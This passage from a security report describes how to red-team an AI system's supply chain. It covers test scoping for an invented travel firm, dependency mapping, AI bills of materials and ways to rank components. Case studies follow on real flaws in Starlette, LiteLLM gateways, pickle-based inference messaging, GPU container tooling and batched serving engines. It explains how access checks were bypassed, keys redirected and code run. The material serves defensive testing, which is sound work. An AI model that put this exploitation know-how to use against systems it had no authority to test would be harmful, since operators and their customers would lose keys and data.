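| In bounds | The chat application; the firm's own gateway and inference engine; its stored weights; the document store and the pipeline that fills it; the firm's build runners and package publishing. |
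| Out of bounds | The hosted model provider, public registries, model repositories, the cloud company's own systems, the payment system and employees' personal devices. |
| Suppliers | Testers may attack copies of open-source packages on isolated machines. The firm asks the model provider for its latest test report, with date and scope. A stand-in replaces the provider in any test of a compromise or outage. |
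| Starting access | Week 1: a customer account. Week 2: a developer account without administrator rights. Week 3: a harmless test program on one build runner. |
| Permitted proof | Copy a planted dummy key; publish a marked package to a private registry; change an answer about a fictitious booking. Testers halt services only on a replica. |
| Network limits | A firewall allows connections only to listed addresses. The firm and the testers both check it each morning. AI agents work behind the same firewall, with instructions that list their targets and forbid all others. |
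| Stop at once if | Testers reach real customer data, another organisation's key or an unlisted address; the live assistant's response time doubles; or either side suspects a real intruder. |
| Who can stop the test | The firm's head of operations or the lead tester, at any hour. Both rehearse the shutdown before week 1. |
| Notification | Testers phone the firm within 15 minutes of a stop. The firm contacts any affected outsider the same day. Testers also report faults that they later find in their own tools or environment, including faults that another client's test reveals. |
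| Records | For each run: date, tool versions, target list, actual network settings, and any AI model and its safeguards. Testers keep these for 12 months and delete captured data after 30 days. |
| Authorisation | The firm's chief technology officer and the testing company's director sign. The firm obtains the cloud company's written consent where its terms require it. |
| Not tested | The model provider's live systems, and the release pipelines of LiteLLM and vLLM. The final report must list them as untested. |

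## Mapping the dependencies and choosing targets

The scope includes many components that testers may attack, so they need a map of the dependencies to choose which ones to spend time on. They build the map first from files that a program can read in seconds, then by asking suppliers questions that no one else can answer.

### Packages, chosen and inherited

Developers list the packages they chose in a file called a manifest. The travel firm's manifest would include LiteLLM, vLLM and perhaps a few dozen more. A manifest usually permits a range of versions, so installing from the same manifest a month apart may put different code on two machines. A lockfile is more useful to testers because it records the exact version of every package selected by the package manager, including transitive dependencies.

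If there is no lockfile, the testers can run the package manager's resolver. It looks up what each chosen package needs, then what those dependencies need, and so on until nothing is missing. The testers should keep the whole tree, not just a list of names, because the tree shows that Starlette came in through both vLLM and LiteLLM, so dropping one would not remove it.

The dependency tree grows quickly. Cesarano and Monperrus looked for at least one open-source project for every job in an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the finished service. A language model suggested candidates, and they kept those whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source. The resulting 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Resolving these led to 11,508 transitive packages with another 309 million lines, nearly four times as much code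 as in the projects themselves.

Few companies would run all 48 projects, and much of the code will never run in any one product. The count is also too low in other ways, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the transitive dependencies of C and C++ programs, and their line count excludes third-party code that developers had copied into a project.

### What loads at run time

Their graph also omits the Linux kernel and graphics drivers, because programs use the versions already on the machine instead of installing them as packages. A driver update can change the outcome of a training run and a live model's answers. Container images are also hard to map. One image often builds on another, which builds on a third, and each may install packages from several sources, so no single manifest lists everything in the final image.

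To fill these gaps, testers watch the system while it runs and record the libraries it loads, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. On the travel firm's inference engine they might find a graphics driver, a model file that the engine downloads at start-up, and a connection that sends usage statistics to an outside server.

Watching which packages load can also miss dependencies, since a library for reading video may not load until the first customer uploads a video. It is therefore best to compare the packages seen loading with those listed as dependencies. A listed package that never seems to load can usually wait, but anything that loads without being on any list needs an explanation.

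### Models, data and prompts

For each model, the map should give the exact file, its hash and its publisher, because a name alone can refer to more than one file. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. The quantised copy tends to keep the original's name even though it can give different answers.

The map should also show what each model came from. Many firms customise a public model by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights, while leaving the original model unchanged. Other developers merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one. A merged model may inherit a hidden flaw from any of the models that went into it.

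Datasets, retrieved documents and prompts belong on the map too. When a firm rewrites its assistant's standing instructions, it changes the product just as it would by installing a new package, but the change doesn't appear in the package list.

### Build tools, keys and distant suppliers

Tools that build a product usually don't appear in it, so testers record which tool runs at each step of the release pipeline, where it comes from, whether its version is fixed, and which credentials it can read. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a pipeline may hold keys to package registries, model repositories and live systems. A tool that only checks code can be as dangerous as the one that publishes it if both can read the publishing key. Plexal and GCSCC add that pipelines commonly fetch scripts and packages from public sites, that updates often start automatically, and that different teams or vendors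 may maintain different stages.

The last step is to trace suppliers, and then their suppliers. The travel firm's contract names the company that hosts its language model, but probably not the cloud company underneath or the contractor that labels the training data. Public sources sometimes help identify them. In the dataset that Cen and colleagues compiled, one source reports that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and another that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients need a larger one. Such a client could depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it.

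Staff may also use unapproved AI tools, which won't appear in any contract or manifest. Expense claims and network logs are good places to look for them.

### What bills of materials contain

An existing bill of materials can provide part of this map. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both began as inventories of packages, versions and suppliers, and now have fields for models and datasets. But *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) says that software for generating AI bills that comply with SPDX 3.0 remains scarce. *AIBoMGen* (2026) adds that few organisations use either kind of bill and that the two formats are sometimes incompatible.

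In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies issued *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (G7, 2026), which asks for details of models, datasets, software, providers, licences and dependencies, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced general American guidance from 2021. According to GRC Report's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Expand Supply Chain Transparency*, the new required fields include each component's licence, the algorithm behind its hash, the tool that produced the bill, and the "generation context". From the context, a tester can see whether the tool worked from the source code, which shows the components developers requested, or from the finished product, which shows the components actually included.

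The G7 guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 agencies also acknowledge that a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI is "not sufficient" by itself and want organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

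A tester who uses an AI bill of materials today will probably find it incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each bill's completeness out of 100. The average was 54, and no model scored above 69.

Even a score of 54 overstates how complete the bills are, because more than a third of it comes from required fields such as the bill's own serial number and format version, which the generator fills in itself. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, and 73% gave a licence. Almost every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any real content. The generator can use only what it finds in a model's public repository, so a developer may have better records in private. A customer who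 relies on the public records will usually get a correctly formatted bill that doesn't identify the training data.

Nobody can reliably fill gaps in a model's training record later or repeat the training exactly, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative history. The AIBoMGen tool therefore creates and signs an AI bill of materials during training, with hashes of the files used.

AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, need a fuller inventory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials" that includes standing instructions, initial memory and connected tool servers. A tool server gives the model a description of each tool, and the model acts on these descriptions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer therefore has to know what authority a server presents to the agent,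 as well as which version is installed. A server that can read a calendar and one that can delete files might look much alike in a package list.

Bills of materials also describe components one at a time. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The researchers recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could produce a complete list of them.

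### Couplings that no package manager records

Some components work only with one specific other component. A package manager can enforce this for code by blocking installs of a library alongside an incompatible version of another, but it can't ensure that a search index is used with the embedding model that produced its vectors.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. The travel firm's embedding model gives each passage and each question two numbers. The search multiplies the passage's first number by the question's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. A higher total means a closer match.

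The passage on cancellations has the numbers (0.9, 0.1), and the passage on luggage has (0.1, 0.9). When a customer asks about cancelling, the model converts the question to (0.8, 0.2). The cancellation passage scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the luggage passage scores 0.26, so the application fetches the cancellation passage.

Now an engineer installs a newer embedding model that uses the two positions the other way round. It converts the same question to (0.2, 0.8). The index still holds the old model's numbers, so the cancellation passage scores 0.26 and the luggage passage 0.74. The assistant therefore answers a question about refunds with the luggage rules. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per passage, but the problem is the same. If the new model produced lists of a different length, the search would stop with an error, which would be much easier to notice.

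Cesarano and Monperrus describe two more couplings of this kind. An adapter contains corrections to one specific base model, and nobody can predict what it will do on another. A prompt may assume that the model answers in a fixed format, which the next program in the chain reads.

Hosted models make couplings harder to manage because the supplier can change the model while the components matched to it stay the same. Cesarano and Monperrus cite tests in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. They propose a lockfile for whole AI systems, which would list every model, index, adapter and prompt and state which must match. This would work for files that the firm stores itself, but for a hosted model it would only record which version the firm wanted, because only the provider can keep an old version running.

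Until such a lockfile exists, the testers can add these couplings to the map by hand. For each one, they can swap a mismatched file into a replica and see whether this triggers an alarm. If it doesn't, an intruder who makes the same swap could also go unnoticed.

### Four ways to rank components

A finished map may contain thousands of components, far more than anyone can test. Mathematicians who study networks measure importance in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which component ranks first. In the definitions below, u → v means that u depends on v.

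- **Direct dependents**, D(v), is the number of components u with u → v.
- **Transitive reach**, R(v), is the number of applications from which a chain of arrows leads to v, however long the chain.
- **Betweenness**, C(v), measures how often v lies on the route between two others. For every pair s and t, take the shortest chains of arrows from s to t and find the fraction that pass through v. C(v) is the sum of these fractions.
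- **PageRank**, P(v), is high if important components depend on v. It equals (1 − d)/N + d × the sum of P(u)/k(u) over every u that depends on v. N is the number of components, k(u) is how many dependencies u has, and d is usually 0.85. A component with no dependencies shares the fraction d of its score equally among all N.

A hypothetical company has six applications. Gateway G serves applications A1 to A4, and inference engine S serves A5 and A6. Both G and S use the web framework W. A security scanner, B, runs in G's release pipeline.

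| Component | Direct dependents | Reach in applications | Betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, web framework | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| G, gateway | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.21 |
| B, scanner | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| S, inference engine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |

G ranks first and B last by number of direct dependents. By reach, W ranks first, because all six applications depend on it through G or S, and B ties with G. If someone tampers with the scanner and uses it to alter the gateway's next release, all four of the gateway's applications receive the altered version.

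B is on the map only because the testers examined the pipeline. Installing G doesn't install B, so a package list would omit it, and the ranking would miss a component that can compromise two thirds of the applications. Attackers reached LiteLLM this way, through a scanner in its pipeline.

Betweenness is a poor guide here. W and B score zero because neither depends on anything else in the graph, so no chain passes through them to another component. Libraries at the bottom of a software stack score zero for the same reason, yet they are often the ones most worth testing. Betweenness is better for finding places where a defender could cut a route, such as a gateway between applications and outside providers.

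PageRank gets W right but rates B about the same as S, although B reaches twice as many applications. The formula splits G's score between G's two dependencies. Splitting made sense for ranking web pages, its original purpose, because a reader follows one link at a time. But a program needs all its dependencies at once. If G had 500 dependencies, PageRank would pass each of them a tiny share of G's score, even though an intruder might need only one of them to compromise G.

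For a security test, reach is the best of the four to start with. It is still an upper limit, because a flaw in W matters to an application only if the application uses the faulty part and an attacker can get to it.

### Privileges and the time to replace a component

A library that formats dates can have the same reach as one that stores passwords, so the testers also consider what an intruder would gain from each component and how long the company would need to replace it. The next table continues the invented example. Its last column multiplies reach by replacement time to estimate how many application-days the company would lose if it had to switch the component off because of a flaw with no fix.

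| Component | What an intruder would gain | Days to replace | Application-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Every incoming request, including login tokens | 30 | 6 × 30 = 180 |
| S | The model's weights and users' questions | 14 | 2 × 14 = 28 |
| G | Keys to all the model providers | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| B | The key that publishes new versions of G | 1 | 0, since the applications run without it |

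S had the smallest reach but ranks second for outages because it takes a long time to replace. B drops to last because the company could remove the scanner tomorrow without customers noticing. Under this report's definition, B is a single point of failure for compromise but not for outages.

An intruder also accumulates access along the arrows. Whoever controls B can publish a new version of G, and that version can read the keys to the model providers. B's own row in the table therefore understates the risk of its compromise. A single combined score would hide this, so it is better to keep separate lists for compromise and for outages.

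With three weeks available, I would be tempted to say W first, but the sensible starting point is B.

The testers can find out within an afternoon whether the scanner can read the publishing key and whether its version is pinned, and both faults are easy to repair. The gateway's stored keys are the next target. A full review of W's code would take most of the remaining time, so the testers should first check whether someone has already published an audit of it.

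### Public rankings of open-source projects

The company can see its own applications, but not how widely the rest of the world relies on W. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes a Criticality Score that tries to measure this. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines signals such as a project's age, its number of contributors, how often they change the code, and how many other projects depend on it. Each signal S contributes

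log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))

where T is a ceiling above which more makes no difference. The score is the weighted average of these terms. The logarithm keeps giant projects from drowning out all the others. With a ceiling of 500,000 dependents, a project with 5,000 has only 1% of the ceiling but gets 65% of the available credit.

Funders can use the score to draw up a first list of projects to audit. It is less suited to finding neglected projects, because active projects score higher. A small library with only one maintainer and no recent releases loses points for both, although both should worry its users.

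### A map of organisations

Cen and colleagues apply similar measures to organisations instead of software. They searched month by month for news about 36 large model providers, from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They found roughly 9,700 organisations and kept the 4,520 that appeared at least three times. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available or could not be checked.

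The top-ranked company depends on the measure. Google has the most connections and the highest betweenness, OpenAI has the highest PageRank, and NVIDIA has the most organisations within two steps downstream. NVIDIA has 1,817 such organisations and Google has 1,773, a difference too small to mean much in an incomplete map.

OpenAI's first place also needs careful interpretation. Cen and colleagues draw their arrows from supplier to customer, the reverse of the worked example. If they ran PageRank on the arrows as drawn, a high score reflects how prominent an organisation's suppliers and investors are, not how many others depend on it. The figures are consistent with this, since NVIDIA, which mainly sells to others, scores 0.011 against OpenAI's 0.033 when only the supply of goods and services counts.

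Cen and colleagues use SpringRank to find which organisations are furthest upstream. It treats each link as a spring that pulls the supplier towards one level above its customer, then finds the levels that stretch the springs least. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first, though it is not among the 15 organisations with the most connections. Like W in the worked example, it has few direct customers but a great many indirect ones.

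They also measure concentration by summing the squares of each company's share of the relationships. Four equal companies would give 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and inverting that gives 4, the number of companies. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for real parts of the map.

| Part of the map | Companies | Sum of squared shares | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
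| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated layer, followed by models. The shares are based on counts of reported relationships, not money, and Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would look even more concentrated. Their claim that concentration is rising is less well supported. Two of their measures rose over time, but so did the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same concentration, which suggests that concentration is falling.

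Cen and colleagues warn that the map's bias towards large model providers skews every ranking. The searches were in English, paywalls blocked some pages, and about 80% of the relationships appear in only one document each. The dataset is a good source of leads about a supplier's suppliers, but a red team should check each lead against the original document. It is much less useful for finding a weak library, partly because the filtered map leaves out individual people.

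## Testing shared code

Like the web framework W in the invented company, Starlette is software that a great many applications rely on indirectly. The testers who found a flaw in it in January 2026 had set out to examine a different program.

### Auditing what lies underneath

Auditors tend to start with well-known projects. In late 2024, OSTIF, Alpha-Omega and the security firm Ada Logics began auditing 25 open-source AI projects, which they chose for popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to AI development (Korczynski and Korczynski). Those criteria favour inference engines and agent frameworks over a general-purpose web library. An audit reaches such a library only if the auditor traces everything the audited code calls.

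In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, OSTIF's founder, Derek, offered the vLLM project a free review. X41 D-Sec, the company that audited vLLM, gives only a very short account of how it discovered the Starlette issue. Its *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* says the company identified the issue on 27 January 2026 during an "unrelated source code audit".

The flaw comes from reading one address in two ways. A web request contains a path, such as /admin, and a separate "Host" header with the name of the site. Starlette's router uses the path to decide which part of the program should answer. But Starlette also joined the header and the path into a full address, split that address up again, and gave the result to developers, many of whom used it in their access checks. It never checked that the header contained only characters allowed in a site's name. Because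 the visitor's software writes the header, a visitor could add a character that moved the point at which the path seemed to begin. The access check then tested a harmless path while the router delivered the request to /admin.

vLLM's access check asked for a key only if the path began with /v1, according to CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)*. With a malformed header the path no longer seemed to begin that way, so vLLM didn't ask for the key and outsiders could use the model for free.

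To find out how widespread the problem was, X41 ran an automated analysis of other projects' code and found several popular ones that based access checks on the rebuilt address. Depending on the project, an attacker could get past a login, make the server contact internal machines or, in some cases, run code on the server itself. X41 then published its search rules so that others could check their own programs.

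An application that uses Starlette is exposed only if it uses the rebuilt address for security decisions, according to OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. A proxy server that rejects malformed headers before passing requests on to the application also protects it. However, SecWest notes that research, evaluation and development systems often have no such proxy. OSTIF also warns that a list of the packages installed on a machine can miss copies of Starlette inside container images. The range of affected versions is unsettled, as X41 confirmed the flaw from version 0.8.3 onwards, whereas OSV lists every version before 1.0.1 as affected.

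One flaw can also make another easier to exploit. In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed that two functions for previewing a tool server would run any command a user supplied (CVE-2026-42271). An attacker first needed a valid key, but even the least privileged key was enough. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai then used the Starlette flaw to get in without a key. A tester who examined either program alone would have underrated both flaws. CISA confirmed on 8 June that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, but nobody had confirmed that attackers were combining it with the Starlette flaw.

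OSTIF describes the repair as an example of a "responsibility gap". Starlette's maintainer proposed a patch on 1 March and released it on 21 May, nearly four months after the discovery. The maintainer could instead have argued that applications should not rely on the rebuilt address, which would have left thousands of projects to change their own code. vLLM's developers made a separate repair, and every operator still had to install the new versions and rebuild any container image that contained an old copy. OSTIF published its longer account partly because so many operators had been slow to update.

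In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes reporting the same flaw in February, independently of X41. (FastAPI is a popular framework built on Starlette, and many AI developers who chose it have never heard of Starlette.) If two researchers found the flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker could have found it too, so testers shouldn't assume that an unpublished flaw is a secret.

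### Searching for copies of a known flaw

A single release could repair Starlette for everyone who installed it, but with copied code someone first has to find every copy.

Oligo Security described such a case in November 2025. In 2024 its researchers had noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running Meta's Llama models, handled network messages dangerously. Programs that exchange messages convert the objects in their memory into a string of bytes (serialisation), and the receiving program rebuilds the objects from those bytes (deserialisation). JSON and some other formats can describe only data, such as numbers, text and lists. Python's pickle format can also include instructions that run while the receiver rebuilds the object. This is convenient between two parts of one program, but it lets a stranger who can send the bytes run code on the receiving machine.

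Meta's code received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library with a function that accepts a message and unpickles it in one step. The connection had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could send a message.

Oligo's researchers then looked for the same combination in other inference software and found it in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

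The published evidence does not fully support The Hacker News's (2025) claim that the root cause was Meta's Llama framework. The comment in SGLang's file shows where that copy came from, and Oligo names the sources of Modular's copy. Oligo also shows a nearly identical pattern in TensorRT-LLM but does not trace it to Meta. Some developers may have made the mistake independently, because people tend to use a one-step function when a library offers one. Oligo notes that the documentation rarely warns of the danger and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples, whether or not they are safe.

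A dependency list would not have revealed any of this, because a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of vLLM misses a file that someone copied from vLLM into SGLang. Searching for ZeroMQ and pickle doesn't help much either. Many programs list ZeroMQ and use it safely, and pickle comes with Python, so it usually isn't listed as a package. The combination can be dangerous even if neither contains a bug.

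Testers therefore have to search the code itself, and there are several ways to do it:

- Comparing hashes finds identical files, but one changed line is enough to hide a copy.
- Comparing passages of text finds lightly edited copies, and comments such as "Adapted from" may point to the original.
- A rule about behaviour, such as "data from the network reaches the unpickling function", can find the flaw even where another developer has rewritten every line.

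A behavioural rule will also flag harmless code, such as a program that accepts pickled messages only from itself, so somebody has to check who can send the data for each result.

Oligo estimated exposure by searching the internet for machines that respond the way ZeroMQ does. It found thousands, some of them clearly production inference servers. The count doesn't show how many AI systems are vulnerable, because ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI and an open connection doesn't reveal whether the program behind it unpickles what it receives. Oligo also lists large companies that have adopted SGLang, but adopting it doesn't mean a company left the vulnerable connection open.

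Six sets of developers had to respond separately.

| Software | Response reported by Oligo in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON (October 2024) |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default in place of the vulnerable one (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data format (June 2025) |
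| SGLang | Acknowledged the analysis but made only incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Remained vulnerable |

Replacing pickle is the strongest of these repairs because it removes the ability to run code. A secret key keeps strangers out, but if pickle remains behind the check, anyone who steals the key can still run code. A safe default protects only the customers who keep it. Testers confirming a repair should therefore send a harmless test message to every mode that a customer can still switch on.

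### Testing under realistic load

An auditor can read an inference engine's code line by line and still miss flaws that appear only when several people use it at once. To save time, the engine processes requests in batches and keeps a store, called the KV cache, of intermediate results for text it has already processed. Two requests that begin with the same text may share a cache entry. If the engine uses the wrong entry for a request, one customer's question can affect another customer's answer.

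Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool, GRIEF, to look for such failures. Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically varied inputs and watching for problems. Most fuzzers vary a single input, such as a damaged file, but GRIEF varies a timetable of ordinary requests that sets who sends what, when, and who cancels. It can delay a request by a fraction of a second, insert a disconnection, or splice two timetables together so that one fills the cache just as the other puts it under pressure. While the engine runs, GRIEF measures delays, memory use and cache activity, and it keeps the timetables that cause unusual behaviour as starting points for the next round.

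It is difficult to tell whether an answer is wrong because of the engine or because language models vary. GRIEF replays the suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which the two answers differ. It then calculates

Δ = log P(replayed token) − log P(original token)

where both probabilities come from the replay. If the original token is among the likeliest few and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie.

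In an invented example, the original answer had "eight" and the replay has "seven". If the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.48 and "eight" 0.46, Δ is only 0.04, and the model could easily have picked either word. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.002, Δ is 6.1. The model would almost never choose "eight" when the request runs undisturbed, so something in the engine probably changed the original answer. For anomalies in the cache itself, GRIEF requires the problem to recur in at least two thirds of repeated runs.

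Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a very small model so that tests would run quickly. They then studied three failures in detail.

The first bug, which now has a CVE number, corrupted the cache. The researchers gave a larger model mathematics problems with known answers, first alone, then alongside an ordinary request, and finally alongside a request that triggered the bug. Only the triggering request changed the answers. The server reported no error, and the wrong answers were fluent and well formatted. An attacker could corrupt an answer but not control its content, and three unrelated trigger texts all produced exactly the same corrupted output.

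The second failure let one customer nearly halt vLLM for everyone else. Eight simulated users normally received the first word of an answer in about 12 milliseconds. An attacker then sent one valid request after another for 47 minutes. In that time only 16 of the users' requests produced a first word, typically after about 19 seconds. The server never crashed, and normal speed returned as soon as the attacker stopped.

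In the third, GRIEF crashed SGLang within about two minutes of starting. The timetable that caused the crash contained 53 events, and SGLang accepted each kind of request on its own. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the server's logs showed normal work just beforehand. An engineer with only the logs would have struggled to find the cause, but GRIEF had saved the timetable and could reproduce the crash in about ten seconds.

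The paper counts 15 potential vulnerabilities, though its breakdown by type adds up to 13. Brachfeld (2026), in a July article for the University of Maryland, gives a later total of 16. Developers had confirmed ten of these, and four had CVE numbers. The confirmed count is safer to use than the totals. In the paper's breakdown, developers had confirmed all seven cases of corrupted data or broken isolation, but only three of the six slowdowns and crashes.

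Brachfeld also reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. This is more serious than the corruption case in the paper, which did not behave like a direct leak. Another vLLM flaw shows that such leaks are possible. According to releasealert.dev, an arithmetic error in versions before 0.27.0 could give one user part or all of another's result from the same batch.

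The work covers two engines that fail in different ways, so it doesn't establish that a bug spread from one to the other. Both engines are designed to save money by letting customers' requests mix. The engines' developers have to make the repairs, but only an operator can test its own combination of model, settings and traffic. Users are unlikely to report these faults correctly because, as Brachfeld points out, they often assume that the model made up the corrupted answer.

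### Testing the component that holds the keys

A model gateway may have far fewer users than a web library, but anyone who breaks into it gets every key it stores. On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM, one such gateway.

The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. LiteLLM lets administrators change its settings and gives other users limited or read-only accounts. The function that changed the settings checked that users were logged in, but not that they were administrators. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that a read-only user could therefore read files on the server, replace the administrators' passwords and make the gateway download and run code.

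The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, let a user choose where the gateway sent a request. The gateway attaches the firm's key when it forwards a request to a model provider, so if the user gave the address of a private server instead, the key would go there. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives severity scores of 8.7 for the missing check and 5.3 for the redirected request, which may surprise a firm whose main fear is losing its keys.

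Both are familiar kinds of mistake, and testers need no knowledge of AI to look for them. Infosecurity Magazine reports Check Point's advice to verify permissions in practice instead of trusting the settings page. With four types of account and 60 functions (invented numbers), a script can try all 240 combinations and compare each result with what the account should be allowed to do. To test for redirected keys, testers can store a dummy key in a replica of the gateway, request a connection to their own server, and check whether the dummy key arrives there.

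These flaws are older than their October publication date suggests. Clubic's *LiteLLM* reports that the developers had fixed the first in version 1.83.0 and the second in version 1.83.9, released on 17 April. Attackers were also active before Check Point published its explanation. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* recorded probes of the vulnerable function from 7 April, the day after its CVE entry appeared, and attempts to read files through it in May. A firm that first heard of the flaws in October should upgrade, look for signs of an intrusion and, if it finds any, replace its keys.

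Estimates of how many firms were exposed are poor. ITPro gives LiteLLM 97 million downloads a month and TechRadar more than 90 million, while Infosecurity Magazine's "almost 100,000" appears to be an error. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so download counts don't measure the number of users. TechRadar adds that many platforms and internal tools contain LiteLLM, so a firm may be running it without having installed it. The travel firm would find such copies by searching its container images and monitoring which programs contact model providers.

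OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) describes the same kind of key-redirection flaw in a much earlier version of LiteLLM, 1.38.10. A later entry, CVE-2026-84377, covers checks that were meant to protect keys but missed some settings that could expose them, or caught a setting in one part of a request but not in another. According to NixOS, the developers fixed this later flaw in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2. A firm that stopped upgrading at 1.83.9, the release named in the October reports, would probably still have it.

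Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how three further flaws, used together, gave an ordinary account full control of the server. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), the cloud security company Wiz found an authentication bypass and a route to cloud credentials, and reported that nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways on the public internet still accepted the default key. A code audit would not find an unchanged default key, because the mistake is in the installation. An expert quoted by SC Media argues that firms should assess a component with this much authority as they would a password vault, not an ordinary open-source package. LiteLLM's record supports that, though its list of flaws must be long partly because so many people are now examining it.

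### One component between customers

Cloud companies that rent out graphics processors often run several customers' programs on the same machine, each in its own container. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects those containers to the processors using a helper program that runs outside the containers and has full control of the machine.

In July 2025, Wiz disclosed that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, accepted some settings from the container it was preparing (CVE-2025-23266). A malicious customer could use a container with crafted settings to make the toolkit load the customer's own code and take over the machine. This would expose other customers' data and models on that machine, even if those customers had kept their own software up to date.

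NVIDIA had to repair the toolkit, and the cloud companies had to install the new version. Customers could do neither, and most could not see which version their provider ran. Wiz advised against relying on containers alone to separate customers and recommended adding a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer. A tester without permission to attack the provider can still ask whether that second barrier exists and test the toolkit on one of the firm's own machines.

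### What AI systems contribute

A human expert found the Starlette flaw by reading code, and software then searched other projects for the same mistake. AI systems can now do much of the reading too.

In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source projects and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can count the ones the systems missed, which is impossible in ordinary code.

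Results from real software have grown quickly since then. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. In April, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These counts are more reliable than most because Mozilla maintains the browser and accepted the findings as real. However, Firefox is a well-funded project with its own security engineers, and a library with one maintainer could not check 271 reports nearly as quickly.

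Attackers benefit as well. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025, and that his company now measures the delay in hours. Attackers began exploiting one LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. Clark credits AI with much of the acceleration. That is his interpretation of the observed delay, and attackers may not need AI to exploit a simple flaw with a clear public description.

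The most promising use of language models for a red team is probably finding copied flaws. A model can detect a dangerous pattern that comparing files would miss because another developer has renamed and rearranged the code. It can also produce a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, so each result needs the same confirmation as a scanner's.

### Signs of a poor test

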